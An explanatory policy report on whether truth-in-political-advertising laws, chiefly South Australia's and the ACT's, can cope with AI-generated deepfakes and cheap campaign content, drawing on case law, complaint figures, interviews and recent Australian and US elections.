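# Can Truth-in-Political-Advertising Laws Cope with AI-Generated Campaign Content?

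## What truth-in-political-advertising laws are and what cheap AI content changes

A truth-in-political-advertising law makes it an offence, or grounds for a correction order, to publish a materially false or misleading statement of fact in election advertising. Such laws are rare. South Australia has had one since 1985 and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) since 2021. Other democracies tend to ban something narrower, such as lies about a candidate's character. Since 2019, more than half of the American states have added a different kind of rule for AI-generated content. The term covers text, images, audio or video that a generative AI system made or substantially altered, whether or not it deceives anyone.

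Mick Sherry, South Australia's Electoral Commissioner, said that election material used to mean "flyers in a letter box drop", and that complaints "skyrocketed" once campaigns moved to Facebook. He was speaking to Yee-Fui Ng, a legal academic at Monash University who studied truth-in-political-advertising laws for the Susan McKinnon Foundation in 2024. Now anyone can also use generative AI to make a convincing false video in minutes. The question is whether laws built for a few hundred leaflets and broadcasts can work in these conditions.

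### What a false-advertising offence has to define

Drafters first have to define an advertisement, which is difficult. The ACT's Electoral Act covers matter "intended or likely to affect voting" and presumes that anything mentioning the election qualifies. In a submission to the ACT Legislative Assembly's *Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election*, Mark Fletcher pointed out that this definition covers a polling-place sign reading "Democracy Sausages This Way". On a strict reading, the electoral commission could fine the people running the barbecue for leaving off an authorisation statement, the notice that names who is legally responsible for an election advertisement. The test in Australian federal law is whether influencing votes was the communication's "dominant purpose", and in June 2026 the Assembly's committee recommended that the ACT adopt it.

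The worry behind the recommendation was a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech because they fear a complaint, a prosecution or its costs. A community council told the inquiry that its ordinary discussions of local infrastructure and housing policy might count as electoral matter. Causes of the effect include vague wording, the expense of a defence and a speaker's doubt that they could prove a true claim in court.

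A law may also apply only for a set period. New Zealand's ban runs for the three days up to polling day, and Ng cites critics who consider it ineffective because the vast majority of advertisements appear earlier.

Ng describes a spectrum that runs from predictions, opinions and promises through unprovable assertions to verifiable facts, and the Australian laws cover only verifiable facts. They don't cover the claim that "X Party is incompetent and untrustworthy", or a forecast that interest rates will rise under the other side. A campaign can therefore avoid the law by rewording most false claims as predictions. Sherry defends the limit by arguing that nobody could administer the law without it, and Ng (2024) recommends keeping it in her final report, *‘Truth in Political Advertising’ Laws*.

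The materiality test excludes small errors. One South Australian complaint, about a claim that somebody had overspent by $5 million when the true figure was $3.8 million, failed as immaterial. A falsehood is material if the advertisement probably misled a substantial number of voters, even without proof that it changed the result.

A legislature must then decide what a speaker must have known to commit an offence. In South Australia and the ACT, the prosecution need not prove that the advertiser was lying, but an advertiser has a defence if they took no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known that it was false. New Zealand's offence requires knowledge that the statement was false. This choice matters more when fakes are convincing, because many people who share them will believe them. A knowledge requirement protects those people, but the person who made the fake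 can also falsely claim to have believed it.

Liability can extend beyond the advertiser. New Zealand allows complaints against broadcasters, but the Australian laws do not cover social media companies. Some countries go further and grant platform immunity, which shields online services from liability for what their users post. Section 230 in the United States is the best-known example. A parliamentary committee in the Australian state of Victoria proposed a compromise in which publishers would not have to check an advertisement beforehand but would have to stop running it after an official finding that it was inaccurate. This looks like the most useful arrangement for anonymous material, since the platform may be the only party anyone can find.

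The remaining questions are who rules on a complaint, how fast, and with what remedy. Electoral commissions know elections and already work quickly during them, but they dislike the job. The Australian Electoral Commission has said that judging candidates' claims would expose it to accusations of bias. John Rau, a former South Australian attorney-general, told Ng that a commissioner must act as judge and jury "on inadequate evidence, with highly agitated people yelling at them", but he still thought no other body could do it in the time available. Courts have more experience of deciding what is misleading, but an election campaign leaves them little time. On polling day, Sherry gives an advertiser two hours to respond.

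The time left before the vote also determines which remedies are useful. An ad can be withdrawn and a correction published before people vote. A fine comes afterwards, and a rich campaign may treat it as an expense. In some places a court can void the election, a drastic step that requires a new one.

### Five kinds of rule

Everything above describes the broadest kind of law, a general ban on false factual claims. A narrower offence covers false claims about a candidate's character. The ACT, for example, also forbids false and defamatory statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct. Kieran Pender, an Australian scholar whom Ng cites, thinks a court might find such a law unnecessary because candidates can already sue for defamation.

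Bans on false claims about how to vote cover errors such as a wrong polling date or wrong instructions for filling in the ballot. These falsehoods are the easiest to judge because the electoral commission sets the procedure. The bans leave nearly all political argument unrestricted.

Disclosure laws and prohibition laws are newer and concern AI. A disclosure law permits AI-generated campaign content if it is labelled as such. *The AI Election Ad Surge* (Sridhar, 2026) reports that 31 American states had laws on election deepfakes by June 2026, and that 28 of them generally required disclosure. A deepfake is realistic AI-generated audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* notes that most of the labelling rules apply only in the 90 days before an election.

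A prohibition law bans certain deepfakes of candidates, usually near an election, even if they are labeled. According to the Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024), Minnesota's version applied for 90 days before an election to deepfakes published without the depicted person's consent and with intent to harm a candidate. A second violation within five years could bring five years in prison. Singapore bans online election advertising that contains realistic but false representations of candidates, according to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026).

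The American laws differ in who can enforce them. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) explains that in most states the depicted candidate can sue whoever paid for the advertisement, that California lets anyone sue, and that in Maryland only the state can act. Most of these laws exempt satire and genuine news reporting. A few states rely instead on a person's right to control their own likeness, which resembles a property right and can be violated without deception.

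### False and AI-generated are different properties

Suppose a mayor is standing for re-election and the campaign has turned to the closure of a library. Here are four invented advertisements against her.

| | Filmed | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | An actor outside the library says that the mayor voted to close it. She did. | A synthetic scene shows a child finding the library doors locked, while a voice says that the mayor voted to close it. She did. |
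| **False claim** | The same actor says that the mayor voted to close the library. She voted to keep it open. | A realistic video shows the mayor telling donors that she closed the library because "readers don't vote". The meeting never took place. |

A general ban on false claims covers only the bottom row, so the child at the locked door would be allowed. AI-specific laws cover the right-hand column and don't apply to the actor who lies about the mayor's vote. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, thinks AI is the wrong target. He told Jackson (2026), in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, that if the concern is deceptive content, it should not matter whether the deceiver used AI, Photoshop or an actor.

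Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, found that nearly all the American labelling laws cover only "materially deceptive" AI content. In most states, the locked-door scene would probably need no label, and neither would much of what campaigns do with these tools, including routine drafting and what some researchers call "soft-fakes", in which the use of AI is deliberately obvious.

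Some advertisements combine a candidate's real words with a fabricated event. In March 2026 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published a video in which an AI-generated James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, read out posts from his X account. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, established that Talarico had written the posts, but he had never read them aloud on camera. A law about deepfakes would easily cover this video, but a law about false statements would have trouble with it because the words were his own.

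The two laws also require different evidence. A complainant can show that the actor lied by producing the council minutes. Proving that an advertiser broke a disclosure law requires establishing how the file was made, and detection tools make mistakes about that. The invented donor meeting is hard to challenge under either approach, because the mayor has to prove that a private conversation never happened.

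### What cheap generation changes

People lied in election advertising long before AI, but one thing AI changes is how many versions of an advertisement a campaign can produce. Sridhar describes campaigns that clone an approved advertisement into hundreds of variations for different audiences. Text messages can vary even more. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports on bots that imitate candidates and hold personalised conversations with thousands of voters at once. South Australia's commission lacks the staff to monitor advertising and relies on complaints, which come mostly from the major parties watching each other. A rival cannot complain about a message it never sees because it went to one voter's phone. If a commission does rule against one wording, it is unclear whether the ruling covers the other versions.

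People can also release content faster now. NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* describes an autumn 2025 test in which OpenAI's video generator typically took under five minutes to make a ten-second clip and produced videos for 16 of 20 false claims. The commission, by contrast, handles a complaint by asking the complainant for evidence, then asking the advertiser for a reply, and often waiting for legal advice. Even the two-hour polling-day deadline leaves time for someone to make and post many more clips, one after another.

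Gueorguieva and colleagues note that ordinary users can now generate text and images with minimal effort, so more people can publish campaign content. The older laws work largely because parties are easy to find and care about their reputations, and because officials can see from the authorisation statement whom to contact. None of this is true of an anonymous account. Ng told the ACT inquiry that the people who make malicious AI content are hard to track down, and that a rule requiring a candidate's consent does not help if nobody knows who ignored it.

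Much of this material consists of organic posts, which the account owner has not paid to distribute. During Australia's 2025 federal election, only 3 per cent of the advertising that participants in an Australian Ad Observatory study received was paid content, according to The Point (2026), an Australian news outlet. A law that defines advertisements as paid placements would miss nearly all of it. South Australia's definition covers parties' Facebook posts, but the ACT's rules on disseminating electoral matter exempt material that people share on social media in a private capacity. That exemption sensibly protects ordinary political talk, but it also gives people a convenient way to start spreading a deepfake.

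The last change is a shift from stating claims to depicting events. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes attack advertisements showing candidates in compromising situations that never occurred. The South Australian offence requires "a statement purporting to be a statement of fact", and a video of a candidate pocketing an envelope of cash makes no statement in words. A court could reasonably hold that realistic footage counts as a statement that the event took place. The advertiser would reply that viewers understood it as satire or dramatisation, which would sometimes be true. In a submission to the ACT inquiry, the Australian National University's Law Reform and Social Justice Research Hubs argued that deepfakes can circumvent existing truth-in-advertising provisions.

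Ng's interim report reached a similar conclusion for a different reason, which was that deepfakes generally fall outside political advertising because parties do not authorise them. That was a fair description in 2024, but it no longer fits the United States well. Political advertisers there had spent at least $137 million on AI-generated advertisements by mid-October 2026, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). When a party puts its own name on a deepfake, the difficulty is no longer finding the publisher but deciding whether the video states a fact.

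Realistic fakes also make it easier for politicians to dismiss damaging but authentic recordings as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen, an advocacy group that helped write several of the state laws, told Jackson that AI gives such politicians cover. None of the five kinds of rule is designed to address this. If a commission receives a complaint about an authentic video in the last days of a campaign, it may have to certify that the video is real while the politician in it insists it is fake.

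## South Australia: forty years of rulings on misleading election advertisements

South Australia's election officials have handled complaints about false advertising for decades, so the state offers the best evidence of how a general ban works in practice. In The New Daily's *Voters want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?* (2026), Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for such laws, argues that 40 years of operation show they are viable. More than 31,500 people in New South Wales have signed a petition for a similar law there. A state can clearly hold elections under this kind of law without disaster, but it is less clear whether the law keeps campaigns honest or how many complaints the system can handle.

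### The offence and where it came from

Under section 113 of the Electoral Act 1985, anyone who "authorises, causes or permits the publication of an electoral advertisement" breaks the law if the advertisement presents as fact something "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". The Electoral Commission of South Australia lists the maximum fine as $5,000 for an individual and $25,000 for a company. An advertiser who claims innocent involvement as a defence has to prove it.

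The federal parliament had tried a broader provision, which covered any election advertisement containing a statement that was untrue, or that was or was likely to be misleading or deceptive. Ng's interim report for the Susan McKinnon Foundation recounts that a parliamentary committee called for its repeal in August 1984 because of the difficulty of separating facts from opinions and predictions, the effect on publishers, and the misuse of court injunctions during campaigns. Parliament repealed it that October, after eight months.

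South Australia's drafters kept the idea but narrowed it to factual claims that mislead to a material extent. Chris Sumner, the attorney-general who introduced the law, told Ng that people used to ask him why a used-car dealer had to tell the truth and a politician didn't. No scandal prompted the law. The Liberals and the Democrats, a smaller party, objected to letting courts issue injunctions during a campaign, so the government dropped that provision. For the next twelve years, officials could prosecute an advertiser but had no statutory power to ask for a correction. Parliament added that power in 1997, and most of the law's practical effect now comes from it.

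### One complaint from start to finish

On 28 February 2022, less than three weeks before a state election, the Labor Party began airing an advertisement in which an ambulance officer said "ramping is worse than ever". Ramping means keeping patients in ambulances outside a hospital because the emergency department has no room for them. The Liberal Party, then in government, complained about the advertisement, according to InDaily's *‘Stress, anxiety’: SA electoral staff worn out running three polls* (2022).

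The Electoral Commission of South Australia's *Candidate Briefing Session* (2026) tells candidates to complain in writing and supply proof, because the commission will not do research or gather further evidence. The proof in this case was easy to find, since the health department publishes ramping data. *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn't everyone else?* (Farrell, 2026) reports 1,522 hours of ramping in February 2022, 47 per cent below the 2,868 hours of October 2021.

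The commission then asks the advertiser for a reply. Sherry told Ng that if polling day is a week away, he may give the advertiser until the next morning. He may also take advice from the Crown Solicitor's Office, which acts for the state government. The commissioner decides on the balance of probabilities, so a breach only has to be more likely than not.

Even with good data, someone has to decide what an advertisement meant. "Worse than ever" could mean worse than in any previous month, which was false. Viewers might also have taken it as a complaint about the long-term trend, or as ordinary campaign exaggeration. Sherry read it as a factual claim, found that it contradicted the health department's figures and announced that it was "inaccurate and misleading". He told Labor to withdraw the advertisement and publish a retraction.

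In most cases the commissioner asks for both, writes the retraction himself and expects the advertiser to publish it where the original appeared. If a campaign has delivered flyers to 30,000 homes on the eve of the vote, there is no time to deliver a correction to each one, so he chooses a substitute such as a newspaper notice or a Facebook post. Parties have found ways to weaken the effect of retractions. David Gully, the deputy commissioner from 1998 to 2023, recalled retractions that repeated the accusation, for which the commission reprimanded the party concerned. Sam Hooper, a lawyer who handles complaints as a Liberal volunteer, described campaigns posting a retraction late at night and then burying it under new posts.

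All this depends on the advertiser's cooperation. The commission's guidance states that the commissioner "may require" a withdrawal, but under the Act he can only request one. If the advertiser refuses, he can apply to the Supreme Court, which must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt before it makes an order. A finding that was sound on the balance of probabilities could easily fail to meet that standard. Sherry has never applied and knows of no predecessor who did.

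Aemon Bourke, Labor's state secretary, told Ng that in 2022 his party disagreed with one of the commissioner's findings, replied with a letter and refused to change the advertisement. The commissioner did not pursue it. Bourke didn't name the advertisement. It may have been the one about ramping, but he remembered the claim as having been public for at least eight weeks, which doesn't fit an advertisement that first aired on 28 February. InDaily reported that Sherry was still considering further action over ramping five months after the election.

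The Liberals had done much the same in 2018. Jay Weatherill, then the Labor premier, told Ng that his party complained about a Liberal claim on electricity prices roughly two months before the vote. By his account, the Liberals kept supplying more information and insisting on their right to be heard, so the commissioner did not find the claim misleading until the day before the election. The Liberals ignored the finding. Weatherill summed up the legal advice that parties get as "what can they do to you?" He lost that election and is hardly a neutral witness, but Bourke's story about his own side makes the account easier to believe.

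Most advertisers comply. Weatherill himself had to correct a Facebook post in 2014, after he told shoppers they could trust a free-range egg code that was not yet in force. In 2021 Peter Malinauskas, then opposition leader and now premier, withdrew a post alleging the government planned to cut the number of doctors and nurses. The commission has therefore been able to get senior politicians to retract false claims on social media, provided they were willing to comply.

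### What the courts have decided

The leading case is *Cameron v Becker* (1995). Labor had broadcast an advertisement saying that under the Liberals "any school with less than three hundred students will be subject to closure". It added that the state had 363 such schools. In a radio interview, however, the Liberal spokesman had said that a few very small schools might close, but "we're not going to be looking at schools with three hundred students". A court convicted Terry Cameron, Labor's state secretary, and he appealed.

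Cameron argued, among other things, that section 113 infringed the constitutional freedom of political communication. Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech, but in 1992 the High Court held that the Constitution implies this narrower freedom, since people cannot choose a government without it. The state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected Cameron's argument. It accepted that the section restricted political speech, but considered the restriction proportionate to the aim of protecting voters from false factual claims.

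*King v Electoral Commissioner* (1998) dealt with a claim that misled by implication. Australian voters rank the candidates, and when a candidate is eliminated, each of that candidate's votes passes to the voter's next preference. A Liberal advertisement warned that a vote for an independent or a Democrat would, "thanks to preferences", elect the Labor leader, Mike Rann. The court found a breach because the wording suggested that those preferences would automatically go to Labor, when no preference deal existed.

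Other cases show the limits of the offence. In *Hanna v Sibbons* (2010) a candidate sued over leaflets calling him "soft on crime", and the court held that this was opinion. In the *Featherston v Tully* litigation of 2002, a candidate had promised never to support a Labor government and then supported one. The court treated the promise as a statement of intention that was not misleading when he made it. The court also held that a breach of section 113 does not by itself void an election. A challenger must show that the advertising probably affected the result, and no one has done so.

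These decisions set a fairly clear but lenient limit for campaigns. A campaign can safely accuse an opponent of failing on crime, but not make a false statement about what the opponent said on the radio.

The constitutional question is less settled than the result in *Cameron* suggests. The High Court has never ruled on section 113, and since 1995 it has developed a more demanding test. A law that burdens political communication must now have a legitimate purpose and be suitable, necessary and adequately balanced. According to Farrell, the legal scholar Kieran Pender argued in 2022 that laws regulating truth might burden freedom of political communication unnecessarily. The section's use of the word "permits" is another worry, because it could cover a broadcaster or a website, although Ng reads the section as aimed at the people who create and authorise advertisements. If outlets refuse political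 advertising because they can't check it, the law restricts far more speech than it needs to.

The section would probably survive a challenge because it covers a narrow class of statements, the fines are small, and the commissioner nearly always begins with a request. The doubt about publishers is more serious for any parliament that wants to extend the law to social media companies, because wider liability would add weight to the strongest argument against the law. A duty that begins only after an official finding would be easier to defend.

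### How many complaints, and how many succeed

Farrell reports 63 objections and two requests for removal at the 2010 election, and 122 objections and 12 requests in 2022. Sherry told Ng that the commission received only 38 complaints in 2018, so the number fell and then roughly tripled in one electoral cycle. Sherry blames social media for the increase.

The official count for 2022 is slightly different. *Chapter 6* of the Electoral Commission of South Australia's report on that election lists 117 allegations of misleading advertising. The commissioner found no breach in 83 of them and had too little evidence to assess another 10. He asked for nine retractions and for 11 advertisements to stop running, sought another remedy in two cases and gave two warnings. Farrell's higher total agrees with the commission's candidate briefing, which attributes 55 per cent of 222 alleged breaches to misleading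 advertising. The difference of five allegations is minor, but the gap between Farrell's 12 removal requests and the 20 requests to stop or retract in the official report is larger and probably comes from a different way of counting.

The Electoral Commission of South Australia also handled complaints about missing authorisation statements and the display of posters. According to the commission, people lodged 379 complaints in 2022, alleging 222 breaches of the Act, of which it substantiated 55. It did not substantiate the other three-quarters or so, but it still had to read them and often had to ask the other side for a reply.

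These numbers are small. Over a four-week campaign, 117 allegations is about four a day, nearly all against organisations with a known address and a lawyer. Council elections give some idea of what happens when advertisers are less organised. InDaily's *Calls to strengthen voter authenticity and retime council elections* (2025) reports 570 alleged breaches at the 2022 council elections, up from 371 in 2018, most of them about misleading or unauthorised material. A separate Act governs those elections, but the same commission runs them. Sherry said most of his compliance problems arise in council elections, because more than a thousand individual candidates take part and many don't know the rules. Cheap AI tools are likely to make state campaigns more like council elections.

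Prosecutions are even rarer. Officials or allies of both major parties were convicted in the 1990s, but Gully could recall no further case until one against a council candidate in 2018. The commission explained in its report on the 2014 election that it was reluctant to prosecute because a case could drag on, cost far more than the maximum fine and have no effect on the result. One person the state prosecuted reportedly called the fine great value for money because of the free publicity.

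### Whether a few extra staff are enough

Advocates say about five staff can administer a law like this, but commissioners describe a much heavier workload. Farrell reports that previous South Australian commissioners thought assessing possible breaches took almost all their time, and that the commissioner planned to double the number of investigators for 2026. According to the Electoral Commission of South Australia's *2024-25 Annual Report* (2025), the whole organisation has only 30 staff, so five would be a sixth of its workforce.

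Both sides may be right, since one is counting investigators and the other is describing the commissioner's workload. Five people can plausibly log complaints, chase replies and assemble the files for four allegations a day. But they can't make the decisions, because the Act gives the power to request a withdrawal to the commissioner, who is also running an election. Hiring more investigators could even make his queue longer. Hooper suggested to Ng that a deputy make some of the rulings and that a government lawyer be kept on standby, which would address the problem better. He also complained that the commission had no way to fast-track complaints that might affect the result, so they waited behind trivial ones.

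In 2009 the commission instead proposed simplifying the test by removing the words about a "material extent". It said that assessing this was an "onerous burden" that diverted attention from managing the election. The change would save time on each complaint but would probably attract many more, because small errors would then count. Weatherill already thinks that minor technical breaches get the same publicity as serious lies.

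The rulings also create a political problem for commissioners. Sherry said that successful complainants go to the media and announce that the independent umpire has caught their opponent lying. Gully dates this habit to about 2014 and remembers party officials holding up the commissioner's letters for the television cameras. The commission warned the parties that it might publish its rulings first. Gully would rather give the decisions to a tribunal and leave the commission to screen complaints.

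The commission's reputation for impartiality seems to have survived so far. Ng's South Australian interviewees, including people from both major parties who had lost rulings, agreed that it was intact. Her interviewees from the commissions in Victoria and New South Wales nevertheless did not want to rule on advertisements at all. Their concern about risk is reasonable, because South Australia built trust in its system over decades of light use, and a commission that started now would get the social media caseload at once.

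### What the interviews show about campaign behaviour

The main argument for section 113 is that it stops false advertisements before anyone publishes them. Complaint counts can't test this, so the evidence comes mostly from people who have run campaigns. Ng's interim report for the Susan McKinnon Foundation drew on 21 interviews, nine of them with South Australians: former premiers and ministers, party officials, a sitting member of parliament and two senior election officials.

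Several described a change in how campaigns check their claims. Weatherill said that Labor's head office would not approve campaign material without a supporting brief of evidence for each one. Bourke said that lawyers vet negative advertisements, and Hooper described similar checks on the Liberal side. A former party official said that one party had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars pulping material over a single word or sentence. The fine had little to do with this caution. According to Weatherill, campaigns fear losing a day of a four-week campaign to a news story about their own dishonesty.

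There is clearer evidence that the law changed campaigns' routines than that it made them more honest. Bourke, who has worked on campaigns for 20 years, told Ng that he didn't think the law had brought about a change as such, and that the tone of advertising was much the same. Gully was also unsure, and called the 2022 election "probably the most rigorous and spiteful" he had seen in a long time. Party officials in states without such a law told Ng that they check their facts too, because being caught in a lie is embarrassing anywhere. They usually call in lawyers only for negative advertisements or when there is a risk of defamation. So the law probably adds a layer of checking to what careful campaigns already do.

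According to the interim report, the South Australian interviewees were unanimous that there had been no chilling effect. In the later interview summaries, however, Josh Teague, a Liberal member of the state parliament, said that one was possible. The pulped leaflets may also be an example. If the party was avoiding a ruling that it might well have won, it withheld lawful speech out of fear of a complaint, though perhaps every leaflet contained a falsehood.

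The interviews also missed the people the law was most likely to deter from making true claims. Ng approached insiders and asked them to suggest others, which is a sensible way to learn how party headquarters works but a poor way to find an independent candidate or a residents' group that dropped a true claim because it couldn't afford a lawyer. Interviews also can't establish how many false advertisements the law prevented. That would require comparing advertisements before and after 1985, or between South Australia and similar states, which Ng did not do.

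The evidence on tactical complaints is stronger, because people were admitting to things their own side does. Hooper said that each party lodges complaints to "bog the other side down", and that he had lodged some on election day just in case. Weatherill described a party that expects to lose a ruling stalling while it looks for a trivial error by its opponent, so that it can say both sides are equally bad. Bourke disagreed that anyone had weaponised section 113, but he did see parties trading complaints about missing authorisation statements. The commissioner has recently treated every Facebook post as a separate advertisement that needs its own statement, which gives the parties many grounds for complaint.

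Sumner considered the weaponisation of complaints the greatest long-term threat to his law and suggested penalties for unjustified ones. Penalties might deter the worst abuse, but they can't remove the incentive. The law deters false advertising because a bad ruling makes headlines, and the prospect of those headlines gives opponents a strong reason to complain.

### Rulings that arrive as the polls close

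The Dunstan by-election of March 2024 tested the system under easy conditions, because it involved only one Adelaide seat and the same experienced parties. A Liberal advertisement attacked "SA Labor's new GP patient tax". Bourke told Ng that he complained about a week before polling day, when people were already voting early, and that the commissioner decided at about 5 pm or 5.30 pm on polling day. AAP's *Utterly remarkable intervention on eve of by-election* reports that the Liberal Party posted the withdrawal on its account less than an hour before the polls closed, when almost everyone who was going to vote had done so.

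This case was simpler than those that deepfakes might create, because the advertiser was a major party and the question was whether Labor had introduced a tax. It still took about a week. Delay by the advertiser and the need for legal advice may explain part of that, but a commissioner who must give the accused a fair hearing will always be slower than someone posting a claim.

Early voting makes the problem worse. The Attorney-General's Department's *2026 State and Voice Election Review* (2026) reports that at the March 2026 state election about 455,000 people voted at early polling places and another 131,500 by post, compared with 578,000 on polling day. A polling-day correction could therefore hardly have affected about half of voters. Bourke pointed out that early voting rewards campaigns for releasing their most doubtful material early. He would shorten the early voting period, while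 Hooper would require the commissioner to decide each complaint within two or three days. Hooper's idea is better because it doesn't make voting harder, but it needs a decision-maker who isn't busy running the election.

The commissioner's approach to claims made before a campaign has also been hard to predict. Section 113 has no fixed start date, but it covers only advertisements calculated to affect an election. The 2021 finding against Malinauskas came months before the vote. According to Bourke, however, a complaint about another Liberal claim of a new Labor tax failed because the claim was made outside the campaign period and did not mention a candidate.

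The 2026 election was the state's first general election under sections 115B and 115C, the new rules on AI-generated advertisements, and no final complaint figures appear to be public yet. Writing the day before the vote, Farrell found no report of a retraction, or even of an objection, and prematurely took this as a sign that the law works. The state government has since appointed Tom Rogers, a former head of the Australian Electoral Commission, to investigate what the premier called "practical failures" in running the election. His terms of reference include the timeliness and consistency of rulings on misleading advertising, and whether the commission properly acted on complaints, which suggests that it received some. AAP's *Review to examine deeply worrying election failures* gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for his report to parliament, and he was still working on it in late November.

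## AI-generated advertisements in Australian elections, 2024 to 2026

Three recent elections show how Australian law treats AI-generated campaign material. When the Australian Capital Territory voted in October 2024, it had a truth-in-political-advertising law but no law about AI. South Australia had both kinds of law when it voted in March 2026. Victoria had neither when it voted in November 2026, and its parties used AI freely.

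Many of the examples come from The Point, which belongs to the Australia Institute. The institute campaigns for truth-in-political-advertising laws, so it has a reason to pick the worst cases.

### The Australian Capital Territory in 2024

The Canberra Liberals were among the first Australian parties to use AI in a campaign. According to The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026), they released an election advertisement made entirely with AI, including a deepfake of Andrew Barr, the Labor chief minister. This was the first general election covered by the territory's truth law, so the advertisement could have been an early test of it.

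Ng (2025), in *Submission to the Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election*, reported what each party told her about complaints after the vote. The Liberals had made one complaint and Independents for Canberra had made two, and neither had received any. The Greens had neither made nor received any. Labor had made none and received three, so all three of the parties' complaints were probably about Labor.

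These figures come from interviews because the commission was still analysing its own data. The commission might have dismissed a voter's complaint about the Barr video without telling the Liberals. But as far as anyone has reported, the commissioner never had to decide whether a deepfake can be a false statement of fact.

The commissioner upheld one complaint, about a Labor advertisement that did not involve AI. It attributed the statement that "women should definitely not be allowed abortions" to Leanne Castley, the deputy Liberal leader. Her actual position was that women should not readily be able to get an abortion on request. Ng cites an ABC News report of the ruling, dated 18 October, the day before polling day.

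The other rulings were slow too. Leigh Cox, who directed the Independents' campaign, said they lodged one complaint three and a half weeks before the election and got an answer a day or two before it. The dispute was over a Labor claim that the Liberals had only ever governed with independents' help. Cox disagreed with the decision but had no chance to contest it, and a couple of Ng's interviewees objected that the law provides no appeal. Allowing appeals would make the process fairer but would also lengthen it unless there were deadlines.

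South Australia's commissioner can attribute delays to having more than a hundred allegations to handle. But if the ACT parties remember correctly, the ACT commissioner took about three weeks even with only a handful of allegations. More staff alone may therefore not speed up rulings, and Ng recommends defined time limits.

Nick Tyrrell, the president of the Canberra Liberals, complained instead that a misleading advertisement had run on prime-time television during the Australian Football League grand final, but the retraction had appeared only on social media. He thought running such an advertisement might be worth the risk if a retraction was the only penalty.

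All of Ng's interviewees supported the law, though none said it had changed how their party checked its advertisements. Ash van Dijk, Labor's territory secretary, said nothing could be done about an anonymous letter sent to a whole suburb, because it carried no authorisation. The letter claimed that the government would knock down all the houses and build apartments. Some anonymous material of this kind was handwritten, so people could evade the law without any technology.

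### South Australia's ban and labelling rule

South Australia's *Electoral (Miscellaneous) Amendment Act 2024* created separate offences for AI by inserting sections 115B and 115C into the Electoral Act. In October 2025, the state's Attorney-General's Department announced in *Robocalls, AI ads banned under electoral reforms* that the bans were in force.

Section 115B prohibits distributing an "artificially generated electoral advertisement" that shows a "simulated person" doing something the real person did not do. It also covers anyone who causes or permits the distribution. The advertisement must contain audio, images or video "generated wholly by artificial intelligence", or content created or altered with a technology listed in regulations. A simulated person is one who "purports to be a depiction of a particular real person", or who resembles a real person so closely that a reasonable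 person who knew that individual would think it was probably them.

An advertiser has a defence if every real person depicted gave written consent. Consent doesn't count if the person is under 17 or has a cognitive impairment, or if someone obtained it by duress or deception. The Act also protects a distributor who took no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known that it broke the rule. Lawyers and the electoral commissioner may distribute such material as part of legal proceedings or official duties. The maximum fine is $5,000 for an individual and $10,000 for a company.

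Section 115C requires a label on AI-generated electoral advertisements, with the same maximum fines. In a video, a voice must read the label for at least three seconds at the beginning or end, and the text must stay on screen throughout. Audio needs the spoken label and a still image needs the written one. Consent does not remove this duty, and the Electoral Commission of South Australia told campaigners that they needed both consent and a label. Section 115C itself contains no defence for an innocent distributor, so a volunteer who passes on a party's unlabelled clip could in principle break the law without knowing it.

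The ban applies even when an advertisement deceives no one, which makes it much wider than section 113, the state's general ban on misleading advertisements. It would probably cover the American video in which an AI-generated James Talarico read out the real Talarico's posts, because the real Talarico never read them aloud. It would also cover an absurd video that no viewer could mistake for real, because it has no exception for satire.

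The ban is narrow in its treatment of partly AI-generated content. A cloned voice presumably counts as wholly AI-generated audio, even if it plays over real footage. But if a campaign films an actor and then uses AI to replace the face, the footage isn't wholly AI-generated, so the ban applies only if the regulations list that technology. An advertiser might also claim that a human editor did part of the work, which would be hard to disprove.

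Enforcement has the same weakness as under section 113. The commissioner can only ask the advertiser to withdraw the material or publish a statement about the breach, and must go to the Supreme Court to compel either. If the advertiser is prosecuted, a court can consider its response to that request when setting a penalty. The fines are also oddly small. A company risks $10,000 for a deepfake but $25,000 for a misleading statement, although a deepfake that made a false factual claim could break both rules.

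No complaint, withdrawal or prosecution under either new section appears to be on the public record. The parties may have obeyed the ban, but breaches may also have gone unnoticed, or the commission may have handled complaints it has not yet reported.

### Victoria's campaign without a truth law

Victorian parties had no such restrictions. The Liberals ran deepfake advertisements based on rumours that Ben Carroll, the Labor premier, sometimes napped during the working day. Labor published a Halloween-themed advertisement that depicted Jess Wilson, the Liberal leader, and Warren Pickering, the leader of the right-wing populist party One Nation, as threatening to "Americanise" Australian healthcare. One Nation launched its campaign with an AI-generated video that The Point, quoting the Guardian, called a "collection of racist tropes".

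The electoral commission could do little about any of this. It told Alexandra Newspapers (*How will AI impact upcoming elections and what is being done*) that no Victorian law regulated truth in political advertising or the use of AI in it, but that it would debunk electoral misinformation on social media, meaning claims about the electoral process. The commissioner, Sven Bluemmel, had said in November 2025 that his organisation cared only about such claims because neither Victoria nor anywhere else in Australia had a truth-in-political-advertising law. Browne (2025) pointed out that South Australia and the ACT both had one.

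The Victorian Electoral Commission also asked council candidates to label AI material voluntarily (*Electoral Commissioner calls for transparency in the use of AI*, 2024). Before an earlier state election, according to its *Misinformation register*, it arranged to refer harmful disinformation to five online platforms, which would consider restricting material that broke the state's Electoral Act or their own policies. A video of a sleeping premier does not break the Act, so the platform would decide under its own policies whether to restrict it.

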